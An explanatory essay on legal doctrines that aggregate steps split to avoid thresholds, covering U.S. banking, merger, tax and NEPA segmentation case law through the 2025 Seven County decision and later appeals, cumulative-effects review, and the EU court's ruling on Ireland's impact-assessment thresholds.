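# Legal doctrines that add up steps split to stay under a threshold

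## Why thresholds invite people to split things up

Many legal duties apply only above a threshold of size, value or effect. In the United States, a bank must report large cash deposits, a company must tell the competition authorities about large purchases of other companies, and a federal agency must write a full study of any project that will significantly affect the environment. People can sometimes avoid such a duty by splitting one undertaking into parts, so that each part stays below the threshold or gets more lenient treatment. Legislators and courts have responded with aggregation rules, under which officials treat several steps as one, or add up their sizes or effects, before applying the underlying rule. Environmental, tax, banking and merger law each have such rules, but they differ considerably in what they count as a single undertaking.

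Thresholds exist because review costs money and most small things do little harm. A town that examined every garden shed as closely as a shopping centre would spend most of its effort on sheds. In *Sizing Up Categories*, Lee Anne Fennell (2021) explains that assessing every case individually would cost too much, so people sort cases into categories and treat everything in a category alike. In *Aggregation and Law*, Porat and Posner (2012) explain that judges similarly divide wrongdoing into separate claims, each with its own threshold, because this makes cases cheaper to decide and lets firms and ordinary people work out in advance what they may do.

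A threshold also discards information. An official who knows only that a project falls below 100 cannot tell whether it is a 99 or a 3, and must treat 99 and 100 as if they differed in kind. Fennell (2024), in *Lumps and Lapses in Tort Law*, compares this to the "thresholding" that turns a greyscale image into black and white. The legal scholar Adam Kolber calls a rule "bumpy" when a gradual change in the facts changes the legal result dramatically. The *Introduction* to a 2021 issue of *Theoretical Inquiries in Law* on the subject explains the term. Anyone whose project is near a threshold has a reason to adjust it slightly so that it falls on the side they prefer.

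Suppose any application to build 100 or more dwellings must undergo review, and a developer wants to build 240. A single application for all 240 would be reviewed. If the developer instead submits three applications for 80 each, they all stay under the threshold and avoid review, even though the same 240 dwellings are built on the same land.

Splitting is worthwhile only if it costs less than the duty it avoids. Suppose, using invented figures, that a review costs the developer 30 in fees and delay, and each additional application costs 5 in duplicated paperwork. Filing three applications instead of one costs an extra 10 and saves 30. If the review still costs 30 for a project of 1,000 dwellings, splitting is not worthwhile, because the developer would need eleven parts to keep each below 100, and the ten extra applications would cost 50. So the temptation is greatest for projects moderately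 above the threshold, and it grows with the burden of the duty.

Replacing a threshold with a gradual charge does not always remove the incentive to split. If the town charges a fee of 1 per dwelling, the developer pays 240 however many applications there are. But if the town charges only for dwellings beyond the first 100, a single project pays 140 and three projects of 80 pay nothing. A gradual charge removes the incentive here only if it starts from zero, so that even the smallest projects pay. Some duties also cannot be divided. A company either notifies the authorities of a purchase or it doesn't, and a quarter of an environmental study may be worth very little. Fennell argues more broadly in *Sizing Up Categories* that finer gradation is not always feasible, and that larger categories are sometimes a cheaper and better way to prevent gaming. Aggregation creates such a category by treating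 the separate steps as one.

### What counts as one thing

If a developer applies separately to build three blocks of 80, whether they pass a town's threshold of 100 depends on the unit of review, the thing that a rule measures against its threshold. The unit might be a project, a transaction, a day's deposits or a holding. If the town measures each application, the developer needs no review. If it measures everything on the site, the developer needs one. If it measures everything the developer has ever built anywhere, even the smallest extension to a house needs a review once the total has passed 100. The right unit is harder to choose when the third block goes up four years after the second, when the developer's cousin owns it, or when it stands across the road and shares only a sewer with the others.

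This difficulty isn't limited to thresholds for buildings. Fennell (2019), in *Slices and Lumps*, a book about how people divide and combine things, finds it throughout law. Courts must decide, for example, when a single crime begins and ends, and whether to judge a driver on the moment before an accident or on years of driving. The driver example also shows that considering a longer period isn't always harsher, since a momentary lapse may look negligent in isolation but forgivable as part of a long careful record. Physical facts don't always settle the matter either. Fennell mentions Pando, an aspen forest in Utah that looks like some 47,000 trees but may be a single organism with one root system. Whether a forester should count it as one or as 47,000 depends on the purpose of the count.

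Thresholds usually exist to limit harm, so it matters how harm grows with size. It may grow in proportion, so that three blocks of 80 dwellings do the same damage as one block of 240, or it may arrive all at once. Fennell uses the example of a fishery that survives more and more fishing with little visible change until the population crashes. If a marsh beside the developer's site can absorb drainage from only 200 dwellings, each block of 80 is harmless alone but the three together destroy the marsh. A reviewer who looked at the blocks one at a time could approve all three in good faith. Adding them up is justified only to the extent that evidence shows their effects combine. Three blocks of 80 in distant valleys may never reach a harmful level anywhere, and a rule that added them up would require a needless review.

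Porat and Posner give an example of what can happen when courts decline to combine separate wrongs. One party obtains a contract through misleading remarks that fall just short of fraud, then breaks it in a way that falls just short of a "material" breach. If either wrong were slightly worse, the other party could cancel. A court would normally judge the two separately, and the other party would lose, although the conduct as a whole may be as bad as conduct that the law condemns. Somebody who foresees this can plan to stay just under both thresholds. Aggregation would close this gap, but the judge would have to decide whether the remarks amount to fraud, whether the breach is material, and whether the two together cross some further threshold. Porat and Posner want courts to aggregate more consistently. They also find plausible the bolder view that courts should aggregate whenever deciding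 takes little time and effort, though they concede that judges may find it hard to know when that is.

Porat and Posner's example is harder than the developer's in one respect, because misleading remarks and a broken promise have no common measure, whereas dwellings can be added together. They observe that courts combine similar claims more readily than dissimilar ones. In the four fields of law that deal with splitting, the adding is mostly easy (environmental effects are an exception), and the dispute is over which parts belong together.

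Leo Katz, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that any rule can stop evasion altogether. Katz and Sandroni (2022), in *Circumvention of Law and the Hidden Logic Behind it*, treat a legal system as a function that picks out the lawful options from those a person has. Someone under deadly attack may kill the attacker only if they cannot escape, so a person who wants to kill lawfully has a reason to get rid of the escape route beforehand. Legislators can respond with an anti-evasion rule that also counts the options the person used to have, but then a cunning person makes the arrangements earlier still, and the rule has to reach further back. Katz and Sandroni prove that a law is immune to this only if it makes each act either always legal or always illegal, whatever the alternatives were, which would leave no room for self-defence or duress.

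The same regress applies to thresholds. If the town adds up everything built within one year, a patient developer will wait a year between blocks. If it adds up five years, some developers will wait five, though fewer, because delay is expensive. If it adds up everything ever built, it closes the gap but brings back the review of sheds that the threshold was meant to avoid. So aggregation can still be useful by making splitting slower and more expensive, even if it doesn't end it. Katz and Sandroni accept that anti-evasion rules reduce manipulation, though they doubt that a law's purpose can easily justify the reduction.

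On that last point their argument seems weaker for thresholds than for self-defence. In *Why What Everybody Thinks About Loopholes Must Be Wrong*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Katz rejects the usual explanation that loopholes arise when a law's wording fails to match its purpose. He points out that devout people openly work around divine commandments without supposing that God drafted them badly. In his view loopholes come from the need to combine several criteria in one decision, much as voting paradoxes come from the need to combine several voters' preferences, and a lawyer who uses them has nothing to be ashamed of. But the developer with three applications is hard to describe in those terms. The town wanted to review developments with the effects of 100 dwellings or more, and the rule missed this one, which has the effects of 240, because it counted applications. In Katz's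 defence, a threshold also serves a second aim, sparing small undertakings the cost of review, and there is no formula for weighing the two aims. That explains why honest people disagree about where the line should be, but it does little to show that a development of 240 dwellings is small enough to be spared review.

### Splitting and three things that resemble it

In accumulation, as in splitting, many small steps add up to something large, but nobody planned to avoid a threshold. Three neighbours who have never spoken might each build 80 dwellings, or one owner might build 80, find that they sell, and build 80 more, twice. The marsh drains in both cases. A rule that punishes evasion does not cover these builders, because they evaded nothing. To protect the marsh, a legislature needs a rule that adds up effects regardless of the builders' intent.

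Porat and Posner describe a factory whose pollution probably injures 25 additional people a year. The harm is spread over many victims, and each would lose in court because none can prove that the factory caused their own illness. On their account, legislatures introduced regulation partly because private lawsuits do not add up harms across people. Much public regulation therefore already aggregates harms. But the statutes contain thresholds of their own, so harms that fall below them can again go uncounted.

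A developer who hears that review starts at 100 dwellings may build 90 and stop. The threshold changed the developer's plans, perhaps on a lawyer's advice, but the project is actually smaller, and nothing the town meant to review has escaped review. A firm that stops hiring just below the headcount at which a labour rule begins does the same thing. Choosing to do less is lawful and often welcome. But when the ninetieth dwelling is finished, the project looks just like the first stage of a split. Katz and Sandroni stress how fluid the boundary is between circumvention and ordinary legal planning, and here the difference may lie entirely in what the developer does next or already intends to do.

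Bundling, the opposite of splitting, joins unlike things so that people must accept or refuse them together. Fennell's example is the standard terms of a lease, which a tenant cannot choose individually. Legislators also use bundling. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Real Reason for Loopholes*, Katz describes the "killer amendment", which opponents attach to a bill to defeat it. It works when one majority prefers the bill to the existing law, another prefers the amended bill to the original, and a third prefers the existing law to the amended bill. Bundling and splitting both exploit the freedom to decide what goes into a single decision, but a rule that adds small things together does not prevent bundling. The remedy for bundling is to consider the parts separately.

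### Four bodies of United States law

Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and Treasury regulations, a bank must file a report with the government when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day. In 1986 Congress made it a crime to break up cash transactions to avoid the report, an offence known as structuring.

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires a buyer to notify the two federal competition authorities, the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice, if the total it will hold as a result of a deal is above a minimum value, unless an exemption applies. Because the Act counts the buyer's total holdings, it has some aggregation built in. Morrison Foerster's *FTC Announces Updated HSR Filing Thresholds for 2026* (2026) gives the minimum as $133.9 million, up from $126.4 million. The Commission adjusts it every year to follow gross national product.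 After notifying, the buyer must in most cases wait 30 days before closing the deal, according to Honigman's *New 2026 HSR Thresholds to Take Effect Mid-February* (2026).

Environmental review began with the National Environmental Policy Act, which Congress passed in 1969 and President Nixon signed on 1 January 1970. A federal agency must prepare a detailed environmental impact statement before it carries out, funds or permits a major action that will significantly affect the environment. The Act sets no number for this threshold, and an agency that reviews a road ten miles at a time may find that no stretch has a significant effect.

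The step-transaction doctrine in tax law differs from the other three because it mostly concerns which category a transaction falls into, such as a sale, a dividend or a reorganisation, and not whether an amount passes a numerical threshold. It allows the tax authorities and the courts to tax formally separate steps as one transaction. It is usually traced to *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), in which the Supreme Court refused to treat a transfer of shares through a short-lived company as a corporate reorganisation, a treatment that would have lowered the owner's tax. The taxpayer gains from the order and form of the steps and need not make any of them small. As with the other doctrines, the court has to decide whether to apply the rules to each step or to the whole series.

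## Environmental review in the United States: when one part of a project may be assessed alone

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) only requires agencies to study a project's environmental effects. An agency may approve a harmful project if it has described the damage fairly. Opponents still value a full study because it takes time, makes facts public and requires officials to compare the project with less harmful alternatives.

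Agencies review their actions at one of three levels. A categorical exclusion covers routine work that an agency has found to be normally harmless, such as repaving an existing road, and needs little paperwork. If the effects are uncertain, the agency writes an environmental assessment, a short document that ends with either a finding of no significant impact or a decision to study further. If the effects are likely to be significant, the agency must prepare an environmental impact statement. It publishes a draft, takes public comments, examines alternatives (including not going ahead) and publishes a final version. Since 2023 the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) has normally limited a statement to 150 pages and two years, and an assessment to 75 pages and one year. Full statements are rare, and much of the litigation concerns the two lower levels. In *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)*,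 Danko, Hernandez and Wagner counted 32 NEPA decisions by federal appeals courts in 2025, of which 15 concerned assessments and 12 concerned statements.

Segmentation, which means assessing connected parts of a project separately, can move a project to a lower level of review. Suppose a new road will fill 40 acres of marsh, and officials would call the loss of 40 acres significant but not the loss of 8. If they assess the road in five sections that each fill 8 acres, they can accurately issue a finding of no significant impact for each section, and nobody writes a full environmental impact statement.

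The other gain from splitting a project is momentum. Once the first part is built, the money spent on it is gone, and refusing the rest would leave that part only half useful. In 1970 the Secretary of Transportation approved the two ends of an expressway in San Antonio, Texas, and put off the middle stretch, which was to cross a large city park. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas and several other southern states, ruled against him in 1971. With both ends finished at the park's edge, the middle could hardly have gone anywhere else. Even an agency that wrote a full impact statement for every section of a road could have no real choice left by the time it reached the last one.

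### Tests for whether a part can stand alone

In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office that the Act created, issued rules requiring all federal agencies to discuss "connected actions" in the same impact statement. Two actions were connected if one automatically triggered another that might need its own statement, if one could not or would not go ahead unless the other came first or at the same time, or if both were interdependent parts of a larger action and depended on it for their justification. Another provision barred agencies from avoiding a finding of significance by breaking an action into small parts. A challenger did not have to prove that anyone intended to evade the Act.

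Courts developed their own criteria alongside the rules. In *Taxpayers Watchdog v. Stanley* (1987), opponents of a planned subway in Los Angeles, about 18 miles long, objected that the federal transit agency had agreed to fund the first four miles based on an assessment of only those four miles. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, considered whether the segment had logical end points and substantial independent utility, whether it left officials free to consider alternatives, and whether it avoided irretrievably committing federal money to closely related projects. A segment has independent utility if it would be worth building even if the other parts never were. The court upheld the agency's decision, accepting that the four-mile line would be useful by itself.

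The Federal Highway Administration has a similar rule for roads, at 23 CFR 771.111(f). A road project must connect logical end points and be long enough for officials to consider environmental matters on a broad scope. It must be usable, and a reasonable use of money, even without further transport improvements in the area. It must also not restrict the choice of alternatives for other reasonably foreseeable improvements. This rule belongs to the Department of Transportation, so the council's 2025 repeal of its own rules did not remove it. However, the department has been revising its environmental procedures since mid-2025.

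In *Thomas v. Peterson* (1985), the Forest Service planned a gravel road a little over four miles long into a roadless part of the Nez Perce National Forest in Idaho, where it meant to sell timber. It assessed the road alone, found no significant impact, and then assessed the timber sales one at a time. Wildlife agencies had warned of sediment in the Salmon River that would harm salmon and steelhead trout, and of damage to wolf habitat. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court covering much of the West, ruled for the challengers and held that the road and the sales were connected actions. The sales could not happen without the road, and the Forest Service would not have built the road without the sales, since its cost-benefit analysis counted the timber as the benefit of the road.

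The Forest Service replied that the sales were too uncertain and too far off to study. The judges answered that sales certain enough to justify building a road were certain enough to study along with it. They added that once the road existed, only timber sales could recover most of its cost, so officials would favour sales that they might have rejected if they had considered the road and the logging together.

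*Delaware Riverkeeper Network v. FERC* (2014) was harder because all the work was of the same kind. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) licenses interstate gas pipelines. A pipeline company was upgrading one long stretch of line through Pennsylvania and New Jersey in four projects, each with its own application. FERC assessed one of them, about 40 miles of new pipe, and found no significant impact without considering the other three alongside it. The D.C. Circuit held that this was unlawful segmentation. The stretch had no branches, so gas that entered at one end passed through all the new pipe on its way to the other, and the four projects overlapped in time. The judges rejected FERC's argument that the projects were independent because each served its own customers under its own contracts. They sent the case back for FERC to consider the projects together.

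The overlap in time mattered a good deal. In 2018 the same court rejected a similar claim about upgrades to a pipeline in New England, partly because FERC had approved one project months before the company applied for the next. A company that can wait between projects therefore has some protection from such claims, much like a developer who waits out a town's counting period.

Independent utility is easy to apply at the extremes. A bridge pier is useless without the bridge, while a bypass around one town is useful without a bypass around another. It is harder to apply to a road that is useful alone but ten times more useful with its extension. In an invented example, the first road costs 50 and brings benefits of 60. An extension across a marsh costs another 50, raises the total benefits to 600, and does 60 worth of damage to the marsh. A different route around the marsh would bring the same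 total benefits and do no damage, but it would cost 130 and could not use any of the first road.

| | Net benefit if officials compare the routes before building anything | Further net benefit once the first road exists |
|---|---|---|
| First road plus extension across the marsh | 600 − 100 − 60 = 440 | 540 − 50 − 60 = 430 |
| Route round the marsh | 600 − 130 = 470 | 540 − 130 = 410 |

Officials who compare both routes at the start choose the one that spares the marsh. If they build the first road before comparing, the 50 already spent cannot be recovered, so the route through the marsh becomes the right choice. The marsh is then lost even though the officials acted reasonably at both stages.

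The first road easily passes a test of independent utility, since it returns 60 at a cost of 50. It also passes the 1978 definition, because it does not depend on the larger scheme for its justification. Some courts have instead considered whether each project would have happened without the other, which is less clear here. A highway department with a limited budget may have many roads that would return more than 60 at the same cost, and may have chosen this one only because it expected the extension. The problem becomes plain only when officials consider whether the first road rules out alternatives for the second, as they had to under *Taxpayers Watchdog* and still have to under the highway rule.

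It makes more sense to treat a part's usefulness on its own as necessary but not sufficient for separate review, and to look hardest at what building the first part rules out. Requiring joint review of any two projects that are worth much more together would be a mistake. Most roads gain from the roads they meet, so the requirement would tie every new street to the whole network. The extension may also never be funded, in which case officials would have delayed a useful road to study one that was never built.

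### *Seven County* and the repeal of the council's rules

The Supreme Court has since made it harder for challengers to use any of these tests, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). The Uinta Basin in Utah holds large deposits of waxy crude oil, which producers now truck out over mountain roads. Seven Utah counties proposed an 88-mile railway to connect the basin to the national network. The Surface Transportation Board, which licenses new railways, approved the line in December 2021 after writing an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages, including appendices. The Board noted that the railway would probably lead to more drilling in the basin and more refining on the Gulf Coast, but it did not study those effects in full. The D.C. Circuit set the approval aside, largely for that reason. The Supreme Court reversed that decision by eight votes to none, according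 to SCOTUSblog.

Justice Kavanaugh, writing for five of the eight justices, gave two reasons. First, courts should accept an agency's choices about how much to study, within a broad zone of reasonableness, because those choices involve judgements of fact and policy that the agency is better placed to make. Second, the Act requires a study of the "proposed action", which he read as the project at hand. In his view, a railway may foreseeably lead to oil wells, but the wells are a separate project, and this breaks the legal chain of cause and effect. He added that an agency need not study the effects of projects it has no authority to regulate, and the Board has no authority over wells or refineries.

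Nobody had accused the counties of splitting a project. Oil companies would drill the wells, if at all, under permits from other authorities. Most of the opinion therefore concerns other people's projects, and only a short passage deals with closely related ones. Kavanaugh's example is a housing development built next door to a ski resort at the same time. He wrote that the question in such a case is whether the two are a single project within the agency's authority. He conceded that there may be a "gray area" in defining the project, and he told courts to accept any reasonable and manageable line, even if they would have drawn a different one. Segmentation remains unlawful, but the agency now has most of the say over whether it has happened.

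Kavanaugh also wrote in the opinion that when an agency gets the line wrong, a court need not cancel the approval unless there is reason to believe that the agency might have refused the project after a fuller study. That condition is hard to meet in a segmentation claim, because the complaint is usually that nobody did the fuller study.

Justice Sotomayor, with Justices Kagan and Jackson, reached the same result on narrower grounds. She reasoned that the Board could not lawfully have refused the railway because of what third parties would do with the oil, so studying the resulting harms would not have helped it decide. She noted that the more authority an agency has to prevent an environmental harm, the more it must study that harm. Her reasoning would excuse an agency from studying a refinery it does not regulate, but it would be a much weaker excuse for an agency that licenses both halves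 of a divided project.

The council's definition of connected actions was no longer in force when the justices ruled. In November 2024, a panel of the D.C. Circuit concluded that the council had never had the power to issue binding rules. President Trump ordered the council in January 2025 to propose repealing its rules, and the repeal took effect on 11 April 2025. The council confirmed the repeal in a final rule in January 2026, according to a review of the first year of decisions after *Seven County* by O'Connor, Schneider and colleagues, lawyers at Latham & Watkins. Each agency now follows its own procedures, which may differ.

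The courts' objection to segmentation does not rest entirely on the repealed rules, since the San Antonio decision came seven years before them. In 2023 Congress also told agencies to evaluate a proposal in one document, where practicable, if several of them must act on it. But Congress did not define what counts as one proposal, and the most detailed definition of connected actions that challengers could cite no longer governs new reviews. Older reviews remain under the old rules, which is why the 2025 pipeline cases still depended on whether actions were connected.

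### Four claims in 2025

Danko and her co-authors list four 2025 appeals decisions on claims of segmentation, and the agencies won all four. Those wins alone are weak evidence of a change, because agencies won outright in 22 of that year's 32 appeals, and FERC, the defendant in three of the four segmentation cases, won all eight of its appeals. The judges' reasons are more informative.

The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, decided *Okeelanta v. Army Corps of Engineers* in March 2025, two months before *Seven County*. The Corps had approved a reservoir near Lake Okeechobee and an artificial marsh to clean the water, and had studied both in one impact statement. Sugar companies that depend on the region's water supply argued that it should also have studied the effects of running the marsh alone. The Corps' permit allowed only testing and monitoring of the marsh, and anything more required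 new written permission and further environmental analysis. The judges held that the companies could sue at once, because the harm from a defective statement occurs when the agency issues it, but ruled against them on the merits. Casemine's *Everglades Restoration Savings Clause Baseline Decision* summarises the ruling as finding that the marsh had independent utility and that the Corps could study its separate operation later, in a supplement. This was a mild form of segmentation, since the Corps had studied the combined project in full and had barred separate operation of the marsh until it did further analysis.

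In August 2025, the D.C. Circuit decided *Sierra Club v. FERC*, about a pipeline that will carry gas from western Texas to Mexico. FERC reviewed 1,000 feet of pipe at the border in a short assessment and left the 157 miles leading up to it to the state regulator. The court acknowledged that FERC could have taken charge of the whole line, but for three decades the agency had generally limited itself to the last stretch of such pipelines, between 703 and 1,400 feet in the examples it cited. The environmental groups first argued that the long pipeline was an indirect effect of the border crossing, but dropped that argument after *Seven County*. They also relied on a FERC regulation about facilities related to a project. The court rejected this argument because no federal agency was authorising the long pipeline, so there was no federal action to review.

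The same groups accused the company of deliberately splitting the project. They said it was describing the line as purely Texan to avoid federal review, and would begin carrying gas from other states once the line was built. The company had told FERC that it might do so later. The judges answered that nobody could know, that a company may keep its options open, and that FERC could look again if the plan turned out to be a ruse. That is a fair answer to a prediction, but if FERC does look again, the pipeline will already be built, and a study of where to put it will be of little use.

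In September 2025, the D.C. Circuit decided another case called *Sierra Club v. FERC*, about a 32-mile pipeline in Tennessee. The pipeline will supply a new gas turbine at a power station owned by the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power producer that is retiring coal-fired units there. The Sierra Club argued that the pipeline and the turbine were connected actions. The court held that they were not, because FERC has no authority over power stations and, after *Seven County*, need not study what it does not regulate. Cornelia Pillard, one of the three judges, did not join that part of the ruling, but she joined the court's fallback reason, which was that any error was harmless. TVA had studied the pipeline and the turbine together in its own 1,662-page statement, FERC had covered the turbine among the cumulative effects of the pipeline and other projects, and the Sierra Club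 could not name any missing information.

On these facts the public probably lost little, but the rule is broader than the facts. Under it, two projects count as separate if they have different regulators, however closely the projects depend on each other. In Tennessee a second federal agency wrote a study of the whole, but in western Texas the other regulator was a state commission, to which the federal Act does not apply.

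The remaining case involved a single company, regulator and set of sites. In November 2019 Gas Transmission Northwest, which carries Canadian gas to the Pacific coast states, told investors about a project to raise the capacity of its pipeline, partly by replacing old compressors with larger ones. (Compressors squeeze the gas so that the same pipe can carry more.) Replacement and reliability work would make up more than three-quarters of the cost. Four months later the company notified FERC that it would replace the compressors at three stations, because the existing ones dated from the early 1970s and might fail. Such replacements are authorised automatically and generally need no environmental review if they do not raise the pipeline's capacity. The new compressors were more powerful than the old ones, so the company promised to install controls that would limit their power. FERC confirmed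 in a one-page report for each station that the work qualified.

The new compressors began operating in October and November 2021. That October, the company also applied to expand capacity at the same three stations. It estimated the expansion's cost at $75.1 million, excluding the $251 million it had spent on the replacements. FERC wrote a full impact statement for the expansion and treated the replacements separately. Environmental groups argued that the two were connected actions and that FERC had never explained how the expansion would be useful without the new compressors.

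In *Gas Transmission Northwest, L.L.C. v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*, decided in October 2025, the Fifth Circuit upheld FERC. The agency had followed its settled policy of exempting replacements, which the judges considered a reasonable and manageable line. The environmental groups pointed out that FERC did not deny that the two phases depended on each other. The court accepted this but relied on Kavanaugh's statement that an agency need not study a separate project simply because it would not exist without the project at hand. The judges also read *Seven County* as a warning against the method of *Delaware Riverkeeper*, in which a court examines for itself how far projects depend on each other and overlap in time. Washington and Oregon, which also opposed the expansion on other grounds, objected that the replacements should never have qualified for automatic approval. The court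 replied that they should have challenged that approval directly. The expansion had already gone into service at the end of 2024, according to Troutman Energy Report's *Fifth Circuit Rejects Pipeline's and Challengers' Petitions for Review of FERC Order* (2025).

The result could easily have been different under the older tests. The replacements had independent utility, because fifty-year-old compressors need replacing whether or not the pipeline grows. The expansion apparently had none, because it used capacity that the replacements had created. Whether the parts are independent therefore depends on which one a court examines, and the 1978 rules treated them as connected if either could not go ahead without the other. Choosing larger machines in 2020 also made the 2021 expansion much cheaper, which is the momentum that worried the judges in *Thomas v. Peterson*. If FERC had considered both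 steps together, it could have compared the larger compressors with machines no bigger than the business needed at the time.

There is still a serious case for deference. Kavanaugh described a cycle in which courts fault agencies for leaving things out, agencies respond with longer studies, and builders abandon projects or pay far more for them. Opponents have used the Act against wind and solar farms as well as oil railways. More than three years after the Board approved the Utah line, construction had not begun. A project's boundary is also always arguable, since every pipeline joins another, and every approval is insecure if a judge can redraw that boundary years later. In the compressor case, a joint study might have found little, since the work took place at existing stations and FERC's statement found almost no significant effects from the expansion. The $251 million figure measures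 spending, which is a poor guide to environmental harm.

Critics can reply that deference makes sense for judgements about facts, but the boundary of a project determines which facts anyone gathers. The sponsor proposes that boundary and has an interest in where it falls. FERC wrote its exemption for basic maintenance and repair of relatively minor facilities, and three compressor replacements costing $251 million do not fit that description well. FERC's own members voted two to one against reconsidering the approval. The requirement to show that a fuller study might have changed the decision is also awkward, because the missing study is the most likely source of that evidence.

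The strength of both arguments depends on the setting. If different companies build the two projects under different regulators, as with the railway and the oil wells, the agency would have to speculate about things it cannot control, and deference seems right. If one company divides its own work at the same sites and brings both halves to the same agency, the agency has little to speculate about, while the company has ample opportunity to game the review by splitting the work. The Supreme Court explained its standard almost entirely by reference to the first situation, but the Fifth Circuit applied it to the second. The passage on closely related projects gave the Fifth Circuit some support, but the ski resort and its neighbouring houses are a weak basis for applying the standard there.

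Courts have continued in the same direction in 2026. O'Connor and colleagues report that the Ninth Circuit, which decided *Thomas v. Peterson*, held in *Arizona Mining Reform Coalition v. U.S. Forest Service* that the Forest Service did not have to study a separate housing development along with a mine. In March a federal trial court in Washington upheld a study of logging that did not trace the effects on carbon emissions nationwide, though that dispute was about how far to follow a project's effects and has little to do with splitting. *Thomas v. Peterson* might still come out the same way, since an agency that counts timber as the benefit of its road would struggle to show that it was reasonable to call the road and the logging separate projects. A more careful agency would leave the timber out of its calculation and list access for firefighters and campers instead. We don't yet know how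 judges will treat such a case under the agencies' new procedures, because agencies must finish reviews under those procedures before anybody can challenge them.

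## Adding up the environmental effects of separate projects

Segmentation tests determine whether several works are really one project, so they cannot deal with unrelated builders who together drain a marsh. The alternative is to assess a project's effects together with those of other projects, whoever carries them out. Environmental lawyers call these combined effects cumulative effects. An official who adds them up must decide how far back to count and who should pay for the study.

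### Coal on the Great Plains

American courts first faced the problem in large government programmes. In the early 1970s the Atomic Energy Commission was developing breeder reactors, which make more nuclear fuel than they burn, and planned to write a separate impact statement for each test plant. In *Scientists' Institute for Public Information v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1973), the D.C. Circuit also required a statement on the combined effects of the whole programme.

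Environmental groups then made the same request for a whole region. The Department of the Interior was leasing federal coal in parts of Wyoming, Montana, North Dakota and South Dakota and approving mining plans there one at a time, and the groups argued that it had to study the whole region before allowing any more mining. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the claim in *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976). Justice Powell, writing for seven of the nine justices, found that the department had a national leasing policy and a number of local proposals, but that nobody had proposed a plan for the region. Without a plan, he reasoned, nobody could predict how much mining there would be, so nobody could analyse its consequences or the alternatives.

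The point about prediction is open to doubt because federal agencies were already taking part in a study of the region's resources. According to a case summary by AASHTO, an association of American state highway officials, the study examined the effects of several levels of development. The stronger ground for the decision was the wording of the Act, which requires a statement only when an agency makes a proposal.

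*Kleppe* also requires an agency to consider the effects of several proposals together if the proposals are before it at the same time and their effects on a region will combine. This duty applies even if the proposals come from rival companies and each has independent utility. But the agency chooses the region, and a court will accept its choice unless it is arbitrary. The duty also does not cover projects that companies are planning but have not yet submitted.

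In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality went well beyond this. Its rules defined a cumulative impact as the impact of an action "when added to other past, present, and reasonably foreseeable" future actions, regardless of who undertook them. Such impacts could result from "individually minor but collectively significant actions" over a period of time. A developer who wanted to fill two acres of a marsh therefore had to account for the thirty acres that other people had already filled.

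The council deleted that definition in 2020, restored it under President Biden, and deleted it again in the general repeal of 2025 (Paterson 2026, *After Cumulative Effects*). In a February 2025 memorandum, the council told agencies to study the reasonably foreseeable effects of their actions and noted that the Act does not use the term "cumulative effects". Since *Seven County* also excuses agencies from studying separate projects that they do not regulate, much of the old analysis is now optional.

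Paterson, who teaches environmental planning, thinks this misreads the Act. Congress declared a policy of preventing damage to the environment and the biosphere, and he believes damage on that scale comes from many actions together. He also relies on *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), in which the Supreme Court expected the Forest Service to discuss ways of reducing a ski resort's harm even where the agency had no power to impose them. He argues that if an agency must describe remedies it does not control, a lack of control is a poor reason for leaving out harms. This is a good argument about the Act's purpose, but eight justices have now agreed, though not all for the same reason, that an agency need not study effects on which it could not act.

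*Kleppe* should survive the repeal, because the Court based it on the statute. It could still matter in cases like Paterson's main example. In 2018 a federal court in Montana faulted the State Department for not studying the combined emissions of the proposed Keystone XL oil pipeline and an expansion of Alberta Clipper, another pipeline from Canada. Paterson believes that *Seven County* would have ruled out such an order because the department regulated only one of the two. But Alberta Clipper also crosses the border, and its owner needed the department's permission to expand it, so the two pipelines look more like the proposals in *Kleppe* than like the railway and the oil wells in Utah.

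### Ireland's size limits

European Union law has dealt with cumulative effects mainly by controlling the thresholds that member states set. The Environmental Impact Assessment Directive, adopted in 1985, is a law that each member state must write into its own legislation. It requires an assessment before an authority permits any project likely to have significant environmental effects because of its nature, size or location. One annex lists projects that always need an assessment, such as motorways. A second lists projects, including peat extraction and new forestry, for which each state may decide case by case whether to require an assessment or may set thresholds.

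Ireland set thresholds by area alone. The European Commission, which enforces EU law, took Ireland to court over them, and the European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Fifth Chamber)* (1999) in *Commission v Ireland* describes what happened under those thresholds.

| Activity | Size below which Irish law required no assessment | What happened below it |
|---|---|---|
| Planting new forest | 70 hectares, counting adjacent land that the same applicant had planted in the previous three years | Several plantings on the Pettigo Plateau, an intact bog of about 2,100 hectares |
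| Reclaiming land | 100 hectares | 59 recent clearances, totalling 256 hectares, in the Burren |
| Extracting peat | 50 hectares | At least 49 companies produced peat, and no project had ever had an assessment |

The Burren is an expanse of bare limestone in County Clare, known for its flowers and archaeology. Farmers had bulldozed the rock level and sown grass, destroying holy wells and ancient field systems. The average clearance covered a little over four hectares, and none came near the limit. At Clonfinane Bog in County Tipperary, a company began cutting peat in 1994 on an area below 50 hectares. No one asked whether it needed an assessment until 1996, when the workings had already passed 50 hectares.

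Ireland's forestry rule already added up adjacent plantings by the same landowner, so a landowner could not avoid an assessment by planting 60 hectares one year and 60 next door the year after. But it did not add up plantings by different landowners, so neighbours could each plant 60 hectares and together cover a whole protected bog without any assessment.

Ireland replied that the Commission had not shown that anyone had abused the limits. The Court held that the Commission did not need to, because the defect was in the wording of the legislation, and a law meant to prevent damage would be of little use if the Commission had to wait for damage before acting. A state exceeds its discretion if its threshold in practice exempts all projects of some type, unless those projects, viewed as a whole, are unlikely to have significant effects. The Court described the problem as a failure to prevent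 the "splitting of projects", but its examples include unrelated developers, so the ruling also covers the accumulation of separate projects.

The judges put the burden on the legislature, telling Ireland to write better thresholds. They suggested setting several, with lower limits for more sensitive places. They did not order a farmer planning another clearance in the Burren to study the 58 earlier ones.

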